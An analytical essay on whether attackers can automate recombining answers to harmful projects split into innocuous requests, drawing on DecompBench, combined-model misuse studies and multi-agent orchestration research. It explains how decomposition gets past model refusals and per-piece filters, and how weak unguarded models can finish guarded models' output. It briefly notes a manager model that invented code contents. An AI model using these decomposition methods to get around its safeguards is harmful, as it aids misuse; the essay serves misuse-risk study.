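# Can attackers automate the recombining of AI answers? Agent scaffolds, stronger models and the need for human skill

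## What is the recomposition bottleneck, and who can do the recombining?

The recomposition bottleneck is a limit on the misuse of AI models. Someone with a harmful project can split it into requests that each look harmless, and a model that would refuse the project may well answer the requests. Recomposition means combining the answers, which also look harmless on their own, into a result that achieves the original goal. This takes skill, and an attacker who lacks it can't complete the project.

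Software can take over some of the work. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. An orchestrator is a model, with its scaffold, that plans a project, assigns subtasks to other models, called worker models, and combines their replies. Whether orchestrators have made the skilled human unnecessary is an empirical question, but answering it requires a clear account of what the human was doing.

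### Why a split project gets past a refusal

Developers usually train large language models to decline harmful requests by continuing their training on harmful queries paired with refusals, as *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes. The model learns to associate certain cues in the wording with refusal. Some of these cues are harmless, so the model also refuses questions it should answer. The same mechanism suggests that the model is unlikely to refuse a request with none of these cues, even if the sender intends harm.

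Developers also want a model to consider who might be asking. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models recommends imagining 1,000 different people sending the same message and choosing the best reply for the whole group. Most people who ask which household chemicals make a dangerous gas are curious or careful, so Claude should tell them what to keep apart. It should be more hesitant to give step-by-step instructions for making the gas. Claude should explain how to whittle a knife, but decline if the asker says they want it to kill their sister.

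In the knife case, both requests involve the same carving, and only the stated purpose differs. Splitting a project into separate requests removes the stated purpose. Each request then looks like one that many innocent people send, so the sensible policy is to answer it. Anthropic mentions users who split a harmful task into innocuous pieces, and suggests that thinking in terms of policies can help with this. It also tells Claude that other safeguards exist and that it need not act as the last one.

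Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, measured how much protection is lost when a harmful task is split into pieces. They built DecompBench, a set of 253 harmful tasks in a simulated workplace with databases, code repositories, chat and file storage, and ran seven models on each task whole and then in pieces. Six of the models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, refused 88.3% to 96.4% of the whole tasks but 5.5% to 16.6% of the split ones, even though declining a single piece counted as a refusal. The seventh, Qwen3-Coder-30B, refused 23.8% of the whole tasks and 1.8% of the split ones. It is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters and run it outside its developer's control. Three separate filter models, which saw each piece on its own, labelled about 97% of the pieces benign.

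The collapse is not always so complete. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) split hard, dangerous biology questions into sub-questions. GPT-5 answered about 1% of the whole questions and 48.3% of the sub-questions, which still leaves an attacker without more than half of the pieces.

Splitting a task also creates a problem for the attacker. An ordinary contractor is told what a part is for, and can warn that something is missing or choose a format that suits the next part. The attacker has to leave out the purpose to get an answer from a worker model, so the model can't tailor its answer to fit the other parts. A person or another system has to do that later.

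### Three jobs, shown on a web shop

Suppose a potter who cannot program wants to sell mugs online. She asks six freelancers one question each, and they never meet or learn what the others are doing. Each designs one part of the shop: the stock database, the product pages, the basket, the postage costs, the card payments or the confirmation e-mail.

Drawing up that list is planning. Dispatching means choosing where to send each question, wording each so that it makes sense alone, and collecting the replies. Integrating turns the six replies into a shop. One orchestrator may do all three jobs, or a different model may do the integrating. The composer is whichever model produces the final result from the fragments.

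Dispatching is mostly clerical, and a model can often do the planning from general knowledge of what a shop contains. Integrating is harder to delegate because it draws on four abilities that together make up integration skill.

The first is noticing gaps. Nobody wrote the piece that lowers the stock count when a mug sells, so the shop will keep selling mugs after the last one is gone. All six answers are good, and none of them shows that a piece is missing. The potter would need to know what a working shop includes to notice the gap.

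She also has to spot errors inside a single fragment. Suppose the postage code charges the domestic rate for parcels to Norway. The code still runs and prints a plausible number, so the error is easy to miss.

Reconciling conflicts is different because no freelancer has made a mistake. The basket stores prices in whole pence, but the payment code reads them as pounds. Each convention is fine on its own, but together they make a £12 mug cost £1,200 at the checkout. Somebody has to choose one convention and change the fragment that uses the other without breaking it.

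The remaining task is to judge the finished whole. A test order can end on a page that thanks the customer even if the money never arrived. To catch this, the potter needs a verifier, which is any check, by test, tool, model or person, that tells a correct step from a wrong one. A web shop is easy to verify, because she can place an order and look at the bank account, but many projects are not. Inspecting the parts one at a time is not enough. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on human judgment in autonomous systems, makes the general point that accidents can arise from interactions among components that all work as designed, so checks on each component cannot replace a check on the system.

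There is some evidence that joining partial answers is separate work from ordinary problem-solving. *The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 32 harmless puzzles. Each model attempted the complete puzzle alone, then two copies of it were given half each and allowed to talk. The puzzles were chosen so that one model could solve them alone, so a drop in the pair's score reflects the joining. In pairs, the weakest models lost roughly half of their solo success. The loss shrank steadily as models became more capable, though even the best ones lost some.

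The faults that Sun and colleagues found in failed conversations closely match the four abilities. Pairs failed to ask for facts they lacked, made claims that neither half of the puzzle supported, did not put the two halves together, and accepted an answer without rechecking it. Failing to combine the halves was the strongest single predictor of the loss. Adding an instruction aimed at each fault removed a substantial part of the loss, so some of the apparent lack of skill may be a lack of habit. An attacker's position is harder in one respect than this comparison suggests, because these partners could ask each other questions, whereas a worker model in a split project has no information that a partner exists.

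### The threat model

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, made the earlier argument that permitted answers can add up to a forbidden one. They write a forbidden text $w$ as

$$w = S(\{e_1, e_2, \ldots, e_n\}),$$

where each $e_i$ is a permitted expression and $S$ is the structure that joins them. A filter can inspect every $e_i$. If each comes from a separate conversation, though, the filter has no access to the other pieces or to $S$, and so nothing forbidden ever passes in front of it. They note that Isaac Asimov had already described a loophole of this kind in his laws of robotics: several robots each perform a step that looks innocent, and a person ends up poisoned.

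The paper's discussion of practical limits also contains an early statement of the bottleneck, which is that the user has to know $S$. In the extreme case, a model will print any letter of the alphabet, and every forbidden text consists of letters, but a user who can put those letters in the right order already has the text. Glukhov and colleagues saw two ways around this. The user might get the structure from the model itself, or a tool that receives the model's outputs might compose them.

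Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, extended the idea to several models. Many harmful projects combine hard but innocent parts with easy but plainly harmful ones. A capable, safety-trained model will do the hard parts, and a weak model without much refusal training will do the harmful ones.

Their threat model has four ingredients:

- a set of models $\mathcal{M}$, where each model $m$ turns a prompt $x$ into an output $o = m(x)$;
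- a transcript $\tau$ of past turns, which at turn $n$ holds one triple $(m_i, x_i, o_i)$ for every earlier turn $i < n$: the model used, the prompt it got and the output it gave;
- a rule $a$ for choosing the next prompt and model, $a(\mathcal{M}, \tau, r) = (x_n, m_n)$;
- a test of success $r$, with $r(o) = 1$ if the output does what the attacker wants and $r(o) = 0$ if it does not.

The attacker applies the rule, reads the new output $o_n$, and wins if $r(o_n) = 1$. Otherwise the attacker adds the turn to the transcript and tries again, up to $N$ turns. In the potter's case, $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of freelancers, $\tau$ is her folder of questions and replies, $a$ is her way of deciding what to ask next and which freelancer to ask, and $r$ is the test of whether the shop works.

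The test applies to a single output, so even excellent fragments don't count as a success until a model combines them. The rule $a$ also receives $r$ as an input, which assumes that the attacker can always tell success from failure. A real attacker has to find a verifier or check the result themselves, and where neither is possible, the formalism has assumed away the fourth part of integration skill.

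In Jones and colleagues' analysis, combining models matters only for an attacker who is limited in some way ("bounded" is their word). An attacker who could produce the harmful result unaided could also "misuse" any single model by having it copy the result out, so combining models would add nothing. They name two natural cases of a bounded attacker. In one, the attack has to run automatically, so a person must fix the strategy beforehand and cannot step in. In the other, the models are superhuman and no person could produce the output alone. They mainly study automation. The recomposition bottleneck concerns a limit that falls between these, where the attacker can step in at every turn but does not know what to do when the pieces fail to fit.

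A limited attacker also gives a baseline for measuring uplift, which is the rise in an attacker's success over what the attacker could do without the model in question. Brown and colleagues compute uplift as the share of harmful tasks that an attack completes with a strong, guarded model, minus the share that a weak, unguarded model completes alone.

### Four integrators

A person is the obvious choice to recombine the answers. In a 2025 espionage campaign cited by Kothamasu and colleagues, the attackers split their operation into phases for Anthropic's Claude Code and directed the phases themselves. People with enough skill can deal with problems that nobody foresaw.

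A fixed script stores that skill in advance. In what Jones and colleagues call manual decomposition, a person works out once how to divide a type of task. The capable model then writes a harmless version, and the weak model alters it. These two steps, run unchanged over 300 test cases, succeed far more often than either model alone. Anybody can run a copy of such a script. It handles the cases its writer had in mind but can't detect a gap in any other.

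When a model does the recombining, no person needs to know the structure beforehand. Jones and colleagues also tested a simple form of this, in which a weak model proposes three related but harmless tasks, a capable model solves them, and the weak model attempts the original task using the solutions as worked examples. This is a loose kind of recomposition because the solutions don't have to fit together.

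Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, give the model more to do. Their attacking model asks a batch of sub-questions, extracts the useful part of each reply, adds it to a growing "knowledge pile", and writes the next batch with the pile in view. After the last round it answers the original question. Later batches can therefore go after what earlier ones missed, which is a rudimentary way of noticing gaps. They measure harm by what the attacking model has learned, since no single reply need be harmful. If $p_0$ is the probability it gave to the correct answer before the exchange and $p_1$ the probability afterwards, the leak is

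$$p_1 \log \frac{p_1}{p_0}.$$

Because of the factor in front, a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 scores a hundred times higher than a rise from 0.001 to 0.009. Both are ninefold, but only the first leaves the attacker believing the right answer. The test questions were multiple choice, and choosing from a list requires much less integration than building something that has to run. For longer projects, the usual measure is a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

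The fourth integrator is a shared working environment, where each step leaves its result for the next. Suppose the potter gives each freelancer in turn the login to the same server, and each installs one part of the shop. When the last one finishes, the shop is complete, although no one ever held all the pieces. DecompBench works this way. A model divides each task into an average of about six subtasks, and the agent carries them out with its conversation history wiped between subtasks, so only the changes to files and databases carry over.

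This arrangement moves the work of integration into the plan, which must specify in advance where every result will go. It is also brittle, since in DecompBench the task is fully divided before the first step runs, and nothing in the set-up revises the division if a step goes wrong. Among the split tasks that fell short of full success, 67.9% to 97.2% were capability failures, meaning the agent tried the task but could not do it, rather than refusing.

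An orchestrator can draw on all of these. It can plan, run scripts, work in a shared environment, repair what breaks, and ask its human operator for help when it gets stuck. The question is whether an unskilled operator with an orchestrator now does as well as a skilled one.

Whether the bottleneck is gone is a narrower question than whether AI helps attackers, and measuring uplift alone can't answer it. Suppose an orchestrator raises unskilled operators from 0 successes in 100 attempts to 20, and skilled operators from 30 to 70. Both groups improve a lot, but the gap between them grows from 30 successes to 50. The bottleneck is gone only if skilled and unskilled operators, using the same orchestrator on the same project, succeed about equally often, and often enough to matter.

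## How reliable must the parts and the checking be for a machine to assemble the whole?

When each step of a project depends on the one before, a single mistake can ruin the result. If there are $n$ steps, and each comes out right with probability $p$ however the others went, the whole succeeds with probability

$$p^n.$$

A worker model that gets 90% of its steps right will fail at a 20-step project about seven times in eight, because the chance of getting every step right is $0.9^{20}$, or about 0.12.

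The count $n$ must include the joins as well as the fragments. In the web shop, getting the basket and the payment code to agree on pence or pounds is a separate step. Cutting a project into more pieces may make each piece easier, which raises $p$, but it also adds joins, which raises $n$.

### What a verifier adds

Suppose a verifier checks each step before the next one starts. It catches a wrong step with probability $d$, in which case the worker tries again. For simplicity, the verifier never rejects a correct step, and the worker can retry without limit.

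Let $q$ be the probability that the step is right when the project moves on. Either the first attempt is right, or it is wrong, the verifier catches it and the retries end well. A retry starts from the same position as the first attempt, so

$$q = p + (1-p)\,d\,q, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad q = \frac{p}{1-(1-p)d}.$$

The whole project then succeeds with probability $q^n$.

| Worker right per attempt ($p$) | Errors caught ($d$) | Step ends right ($q$) | Success over 20 steps | Success over 100 steps |
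|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | none | 90% | 12% | under 0.01% |
| 95% | none | 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 50% | 94.7% | 34% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 90% | 98.9% | 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 99% | 99.9% | 98% | 89% |

Halving the worker's error rate gives about the same overall success rate as catching half of its errors (36% against 34%). But a good verifier catches far more than half. Without a verifier, the worker's error rate would have to fall from 10% to about 1.1% to reach 80% overall success.

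Retrying also adds little work. With $d = 0.9$, a step takes 1.1 attempts on average, so the 20 steps take about 22 attempts. Even if the worker may retry each step only once, the project succeeds 68% of the time.

Where the check happens matters a great deal. Suppose an attacker can test the finished product perfectly but cannot check the individual steps. If each run has a 12% chance of success, getting one that passes takes about eight complete runs on average, or 165 steps of work. With 100 steps instead of 20, it takes nearly 38,000 complete runs. A failed final test may also give little indication of which step to repair, and finding that step takes integration skill.

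### Where this arithmetic breaks down

The formula assumes that each retry is independent of earlier attempts, but a model that lacks a fact will usually still lack it on the second attempt. If a worker has a 10% error rate because it always fails one type of step that makes up a tenth of all steps, then a project of 20 randomly mixed steps again has a 12% chance of containing no such step. Retrying doesn't raise that chance. A verifier can at most show the operator which steps the worker keeps failing.

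The worker and verifier can also make the same errors. A verifier that is a copy of the worker is likely to miss the mistakes it would have made itself, so its $d$ may be much lower on real errors than on errors a tester planted.

Correlation between errors sometimes helps. If 90% of runs are right at every step and 10% are wrong at every step, each step is still right 90% of the time, but the whole also succeeds 90% of the time. The remedy for a bad run is then to start again.

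False alarms are another complication. If the verifier rejects a right step with probability $f$, the formula becomes

$$q = \frac{p(1-f)}{p(1-f) + (1-p)(1-d)}.$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $d = 0.9$, raising $f$ from 0 to 0.2 lowers success over 20 steps only from 80% to 76%, and raises the work from 22 attempts to 27. A verifier that rejects 90% of all fragments, good or bad, also has $d = 0.9$, but success drops to 12%, the same as with no checking, and each step takes ten attempts on average. An operator who distrusts every fragment equally is this kind of verifier. Success depends on telling good fragments from bad, and a high catch rate alone doesn't show that a verifier can do this.

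Steps that nobody can check reduce the chance of success more. If the verifier catches 90% of errors on 15 of the 20 steps but can't check the other five, the chance of success drops from 80% to 50%. Making the verifier perfect on the 15 steps would raise it only to 59%, because the chance that all five unchecked steps succeed is $0.9^5$. In a split project, the joins between fragments may well be among the unchecked steps, since a verifier that sees one fragment at a time has nothing to compare it with.

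### A million steps without an error

Repetition can sometimes replace a verifier. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used it to get a small model through a very long task, the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks take $2^{20}-1$ moves, or 1,048,575. In the earlier tests that prompted the work, leading models that had to write out every move did well with up to five or six disks, but their performance dropped sharply beyond that.

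The MAKER system makes one move per model call. Each call receives the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It returns the next move and the new position, and the next call receives both.

For every move, the system samples answers until one answer has $k$ more votes than any other. If the right answer has probability $p$ and faces a single rival, it wins the vote with probability

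$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

At $p = 0.9$ and $k = 2$ this comes to 98.8%, about what a verifier that catches 89% of errors would achieve. With $k = 3$, a 20-step project succeeds 97% of the time and takes about 75 calls. The vote works without anyone knowing the right answer to any step, as long as the right answer is more common than any single wrong one.

The third ingredient is discarding suspect replies. Meyerson and colleagues threw out any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (the short chunks of text that models read and write). About one in a thousand short answers was wrong, compared with roughly one in ten answers longer than about 700 tokens. A long answer usually meant that the model had become confused early and was making no progress.

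To see what all this costs, let $c$ be the price of producing one step and $m$ the number of steps handled in each call. In this section's notation, the paper's formula for the expected cost of the whole task, before allowing for discarded replies, is

$$\text{cost} \approx \frac{c\,n\,k}{p^{\,m-1}(2p-1)}.$$

The margin $k$ needed for a given chance of overall success grows only with the logarithm of $n$. For a 95% chance with $p = 0.9$, a 20-step task needs $k = 3$ and a million-step task needs $k = 8$. With one step per call, the number of calls therefore grows in proportion to $n \ln n$, only slightly faster than the number of steps.

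The factor $p^{m-1}$ drives up the cost because votes count together only when the answers match in full, and long answers rarely do. At $p = 0.9$, giving each call ten steps multiplies the cost by about 2.6, and giving it a hundred steps multiplies it by about 34,000, before a small saving in $k$. These increases are the argument for dividing a task into the smallest possible steps.

The full run used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without extended reasoning, with $k = 3$. It made every move correctly, but some errors were shared. The first two votes were both wrong on more steps than chance would predict, though discarding suspect replies made this less common. One step needed 18 rounds of voting. In the wrong replies the paper prints for that step, the model read a list from the wrong end and mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one.

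### When nobody has the plan

The million-step result shows that a task's length alone need not stop a machine that already has a correct plan. Meyerson and colleagues separate "insights" (ideas and strategies) from "execution", and they tested execution. Every call received the procedure for solving the puzzle, and a person had decided what counted as a step.

Someone with a new project has neither of these. They also can't estimate $p$ as the experimenters did, by comparing sample answers with known solutions, so they don't know how large a margin to require.

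The puzzle also differs from a split project in what each step receives. Each call in the puzzle received the complete position, so there was no need to infer what other calls had done. A worker model in a split project can't be given the complete state if that would reveal the project's purpose.

Voting doesn't fix this. Suppose the potter asks for the basket code ten times and the payment code ten times, and takes the most common answer to each. Most of the basket answers use pence and most of the payment answers use pounds, so the mug still costs £1,200. Someone can catch the conflict only by comparing the two fragments, which happens after both votes.

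Meyerson and colleagues made a small attempt at the harder problem. In their version, models propose ways to break a task in two, vote on the proposals, solve the parts and vote on how to combine them. With enough votes, it solved every multiplication of two five-digit numbers in the test and reached 95% on six-digit numbers. The models both chose the parts and recombined them. But multiplication has a standard method, an exact answer and parts that combine by simple rules, so the result is weak evidence about projects whose parts are hard to identify.

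The result matters more for attackers who use a plan they don't understand. A skilled person could write the plan once, and a cheap model could then carry out its many steps for them. This would extend the fixed script described earlier to much longer projects.

Meyerson and colleagues also expect fine decomposition to improve safety, because a model with a narrow task has little influence and is easier to audit. That seems reasonable when whoever splits the task is honest. But in DecompBench, a set of harmful tasks split into pieces, nearly all the pieces got past the filters because each was seen without the rest of the task.

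### When a team does worse than one model

Real projects involve searching, using tools and reacting to the results, so the value of $p$ depends on how the work is organised. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic test of this. It compared 260 configurations, covering nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, five ways of organising the work and six benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). There were 260 rather than 270 because one model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks.

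The five arrangements were:

- a single agent that does everything;
- three independent agents whose answers the system simply joins together, with no cross-checking;
- a central orchestrator that directs three agents over up to five rounds and checks their work;
- three agents that debate with each other and have no leader;
- a hybrid, with an orchestrator and some direct contact between the agents.

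Kim and colleagues gave every arrangement the same tools, task instructions and overall computing budget, so the members of a team had to share the budget that a single agent had to itself. The results below show how the two arrangements closest to a split project changed performance relative to the single agent's average score.

| Benchmark | Type of task | Single agent | Central orchestrator | Independent agents |
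|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| WorkBench | office tasks with many tools | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | finding facts across many web pages | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| SWE-bench Verified | repairing software | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Terminal-Bench | command-line work | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| PlanCraft | planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |

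The average change over all teams and benchmarks was −0.3%, but individual results varied very widely. On the financial tasks, one agent can read regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations, and the orchestrator then combines three reports that hardly depend on one another. In PlanCraft, each action changes what is possible next. A single agent looks up a recipe, moves the materials and crafts the object. A team assigns one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent can already see, and uses its budget on messages about it.

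Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tend to hurt once a single agent scores above about 45%, because there is less room to improve and the overhead of coordination stays the same. This rule was right for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark in software repair and command-line work.

This finding is less certain than the precise figure makes it look. The statistical term that expresses it directly, the interaction between a single agent's score and the number of agents, has a p-value of 0.004 in the main analysis but 0.105 once the analysis allows for similarity among results from the same benchmark. A low single-agent score also isn't enough to make a team worthwhile. Single agents averaged 34.4% on Terminal-Bench, and adding an orchestrator made the results worse.

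The most quoted finding is that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, while a central orchestrator held this to 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, from records of the agents' work, of the extra effort that coordination failures cause, not counts of failed tasks. The effect on final results was far smaller. Averaged over the six benchmarks, single agents succeeded 46.6% of the time, independent agents 37.0% and centrally coordinated agents 46.3%. Compared with single agents, the failure rate rose by a factor of about 1.2 without checking and hardly changed with it. Error amplification also had no statistically significant effect on success after the analysis accounted for the other measures of coordination.

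Central checking did reduce the faults that matter for recomposition. Agents failed to use an earlier fact they needed in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases at baseline, but in only 8.3% with an orchestrator. The contradiction rate fell from a baseline of 12.3% to 18.7% down to 9.1%. When agents checked one another or an orchestrator checked them, factual errors fell by 22.7% on average, and by 31.4% on the financial tasks, where numbers are easy to compare.

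If the same 22.7% cut in errors applied to every step of the 20-step project, success would rise from 12% to about 20%. The comparison is rough because Kim and colleagues measured errors in whole traces of work rather than separate steps. Still, it suggests that having models review each other's work is far less effective than the verifier with $d = 0.9$.

Kim and colleagues fitted an equation to predict success from the model's ability, the task and the measures of coordination. Its cross-validated $R^2$ is 0.373, so it accounts for about 37% of the variation in results it had not seen. A simpler equation with only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the coordination measures add little. The full equation picked the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations. On three newer models, however, it wrongly predicted every time that the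 hybrid would do best, so the direction of the findings is more useful than the equation.

Larger teams have the same problem. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had between 1 and 32 agents build web applications, including an online shop. Token use per agent was lowest at around eight agents and then rose, while total token use grew throughout. Their scaling test didn't measure the quality of the finished software, but the result fits Kim and colleagues' finding that the number of turns grows faster than the number of agents.

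### Models trained to orchestrate

Kim and colleagues used the models as released, without training them to manage or be managed. *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?* (2026) suggests that this lack of training matters. Models learn to read files, edit code and run commands within one continuous session, and they revert to working that way when they have to delegate. One manager without access to the files asked an imaginary user for permission to read them. At other times it described repairs without assigning them, or invented the contents of the code. When a manager had access to the files, it stopped delegating and results got worse.

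Several groups have since trained models for the role, mostly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and training strengthens the ones that score well. The simplest systems learn only which model to send a request to. The orchestrator in the *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) picks one model from a pool, and that model handles the request alone, so there are no answers to recombine.

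*Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (2025) went further, with a model that writes the subtasks and decides which workers see each other's output. *GVS5H* (2026) gives the model's size as 7 billion parameters, and its workers were much larger. During training, the model learned to use planners, give targeted instructions and have workers check and refine answers, and it came to outperform every worker it directed. So an orchestrator can be weaker than its workers, at least on tasks where it has been trained to use them.

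Models have to learn to coordinate. In *Disentangling Intrinsic Importance from Emergent Structure in Multi-Expert Orchestration* (2026), a team of three 8-billion-parameter models scored 61.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, after one round of training, while its best member scored 78.2% alone. After five rounds, the team scored 82.7%. It also beat its best member on school mathematics and short programming problems. These tests have questions with one fixed answer and no changing environment, and Kim and colleagues say teams usually look good on tests of this type.

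Training now covers the later stages of a project too. *E³-Orch* (2026) trains an orchestrator that sets milestones, works out how tasks depend on each other, assigns them and revises the plan when results come in. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) trains a single model to delegate to copies of itself and combine their results. This is close to training integration skill directly.

There is less evidence about commercial systems. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) found only one industrial developer that explicitly disclosed training its orchestrator in this way. Moonshot reports that its Kimi K2.5 can coordinate up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 steps, but those figures don't measure how often the assembled result is right.

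Revising a plan helps even without special training. In *AgentOrch* (2026), models wrote a complete workflow in advance and then revised it after seeing how it ran, which helped all eight models tested. For three of them, revisions based only on errors found before anything ran recovered 75.5% of the gain, so a check needing little compute could find many of the faults in the plan itself. DecompBench had no such revision, so its figures may understate what a better scaffold could do. Training on complete workflows raised the accuracy of the plans by a further 12.18 percentage points on average across five models, counting the better of two training methods for each. For two of the five, adding reinforcement learning to ordinary training on examples did not improve that accuracy.

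*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that orchestration can't make any individual worker more capable, and that a stronger model will still do tasks that no arrangement of weaker ones can. Its formal version covers an orchestrator that selects among the workers' outputs, which can only return something that one of them could produce, whereas recomposition can return something that none of them produced. In the million-step solution, for example, no single call wrote more than one move, but each worker still had to be capable of the step it took.

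Trained orchestrators can therefore raise $p$ by writing better plans and $d$ by scheduling more checks, but the limits in the arithmetic remain. Training that rewards success needs a way to recognise it, so it works best on tasks that are already easy to verify. *Recursive Agent Optimization* leaves open how well such training will transfer to difficult, open-ended tasks. An attacker also can't use some of what the orchestrators learn. The Conductor did well partly by telling workers to share their reasoning, but workers that share enough of it may infer the project's purpose.

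### The price of a forced split

The fair comparison is between an attacker who has to split a project and one whose equally capable model will do all of it. Only a model that does the whole project can shape each part to fit the next, so more of the answers in a split project will need repair.

Suppose the willing model gets 95% of steps right and the split lowers this to 90%. The difference in success over 20 steps then depends heavily on the verifier.

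| Checking | One willing model | Forced split |
|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 36% | 12% |
| 90% of errors caught on every step | 90% | 80% |
| 90% caught on 15 steps, none on the other five | 72% | 50% |

Without checking, an attacker who splits a task loses two-thirds of their successes. With a good verifier, they lose about a ninth and need some extra attempts. The attacker therefore still depends on somebody who can check how the pieces fit together, unless the machine can do this itself and so remove most of the penalty.

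The drop from 95% to 90% is an assumption, and Kim and colleagues' results suggest that the true figure depends on how the project is structured. If the parts are nearly independent, as in the financial tasks, splitting the work may barely reduce success, and a team can even outperform a single agent. If every step depends on the latest state of the work, success may fall by half even with an orchestrator. Their agents were free to discuss the goal, so splitting a project while hiding its goal should work somewhat less well.

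An attacker's willing model may also be weaker than the guarded models that do the hard parts. Kim and colleagues tested a similar arrangement on BrowseComp-Plus, with a weak orchestrator directing strong workers. Compared with a team of only the stronger model, success fell by 13 percentage points for OpenAI's models and 14 for Google's. For Anthropic's models, the paper gives two different baselines, which imply either a loss of 1 point or a gain of 10. In all three families, a weak orchestrator with strong workers did slightly better than a strong orchestrator with weak workers. This result favors an attacker whose access is limited in this way, but the test covers only one benchmark and models from 2025.

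Splitting also takes more work. In the same study, centrally coordinated teams needed 27.7 turns on average, compared with 7.2 for a single agent. Attackers may be able to tolerate this, since the experiment kept budgets equal for the sake of comparison and attackers don't face that limit.

Refusals of individual pieces also add work, but they are easy to notice, so a refusal behaves like an error that the verifier always catches. If another model will answer, getting the piece takes one more request. If none will, someone has to know enough to supply the missing piece.

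## What have experiments found when models do the recombining?

Three studies have measured what happens when software carries a split project through to the end without human intervention, but they required very different amounts of integration. In the main experiment by Jones and colleagues, a weak model had to alter one program that already ran. In the test by Brown and colleagues, a weak model had to choose one of four supplied answers using some notes. The agents that Kothamasu and colleagues tested didn't have to assemble anything at the end, because all their work went into the same databases and files.

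### Editing a program that already works

Jones and colleagues ran their experiments in the spring of 2024, so the models are old. The guarded models were Claude 3 Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, from smallest to largest, and the weak models were open-weight models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families. In the main experiment, the attacker wanted a program that worked but contained a chosen security flaw. Claude 3 Opus wrote 100 programming questions and three possible flaws for each, which gave 300 test cases. A person designed the split, in which the guarded model wrote a harmless program and the weak model then edited the flaw into it.

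An output counted as a success only if GPT-4 judged that the program would run without changes and that its flaw could be exploited. Each weak model was also tested alone, both in a single step and in the same two steps, to show whether any gain came from splitting the task or from the stronger model.

| Composer | Alone, one step | Alone, two steps | Editing Haiku's program | Editing Opus's program |
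|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 11.0% | 10.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 39.0% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17.0% | 42.0% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 16.3% | 24.3% | 31.3% |

Opus alone never succeeded because it refused every time. In a summary for lay readers, Jones and colleagues wrote that combinations sometimes outperform single models "by a factor of ten". That is true of Llama 2 70B, but Mistral 7B's success rate only doubled, and Mixtral's rose by six points, which is less than twice the standard error of the difference. Without a stronger partner, Mistral 7B and Mixtral both did worse in two steps than in one.

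The choice of composer, the weak model that edits the programs, made more difference than the choice of guarded model. Llama 2 70B did almost as well with programs from Haiku as with programs from Opus. With Opus's programs, success ranged from 4.0% to 49.7% across composers. The low scores were largely due to refusals, since Llama 2 13B refused 84% of the edits and Llama 2 7B refused 45%. The other three composers almost never refused, and their success still ranged from 31.3% to 49.7%.

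Mistral 7B and its larger relative Mixtral did about equally well alone, but Mistral 7B was a much better editor. So a model's success at the whole task didn't predict how well it would finish work it hadn't started. This fits the evidence from Sun and colleagues' puzzles that joining partial answers is partly a separate ability.

It is still a light form of integration. The composer received one complete program rather than several fragments, and had to make one change without breaking the rest. The person who designed the split had made sure there were no gaps or conflicting conventions.

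The success rates also depend on a judge that read the programs instead of running them. Jones and colleagues argue that its mistakes should affect single models and combinations alike, and that a jump from 3% to 43% is too large for such mistakes to explain. That seems right for the comparison, but the 43% itself may still be inaccurate. They also tested image generators, scoring explicit pictures by hand without knowing which method had made each one. Combinations succeeded more often there too, with success rising from 2% to 30% on one set of scenes.

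Having experts check all 12,000 outputs would have cost too much, and some of the researchers struggled to tell whether a program was correct without a model's help. An attacker would face the same problem. If the attacker has a reliable test and the attempts are independent, a 43% success rate means it takes 2.3 attempts on average to get a working program. Without such a test, the attacker can't tell which programs work, and more than half of them are faulty.

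### When the weak model plans as well

Jones and colleagues also tested automatic splitting, in which the weak model proposes three related tasks, the guarded model solves them, and the weak model then works from the solutions.

Success rates were much lower on 130 hacking scripts, again devised by Claude 3 Opus and judged by GPT-4. Mixtral succeeded on 14 scripts (10.8%) alone and 28 (21.5%) with solutions from Opus, while Mistral 7B went from three to seven. Mixtral was the better composer here, although it had been worse at editing programs, so how well a model works as a composer seems to depend on the kind of combining the task requires.

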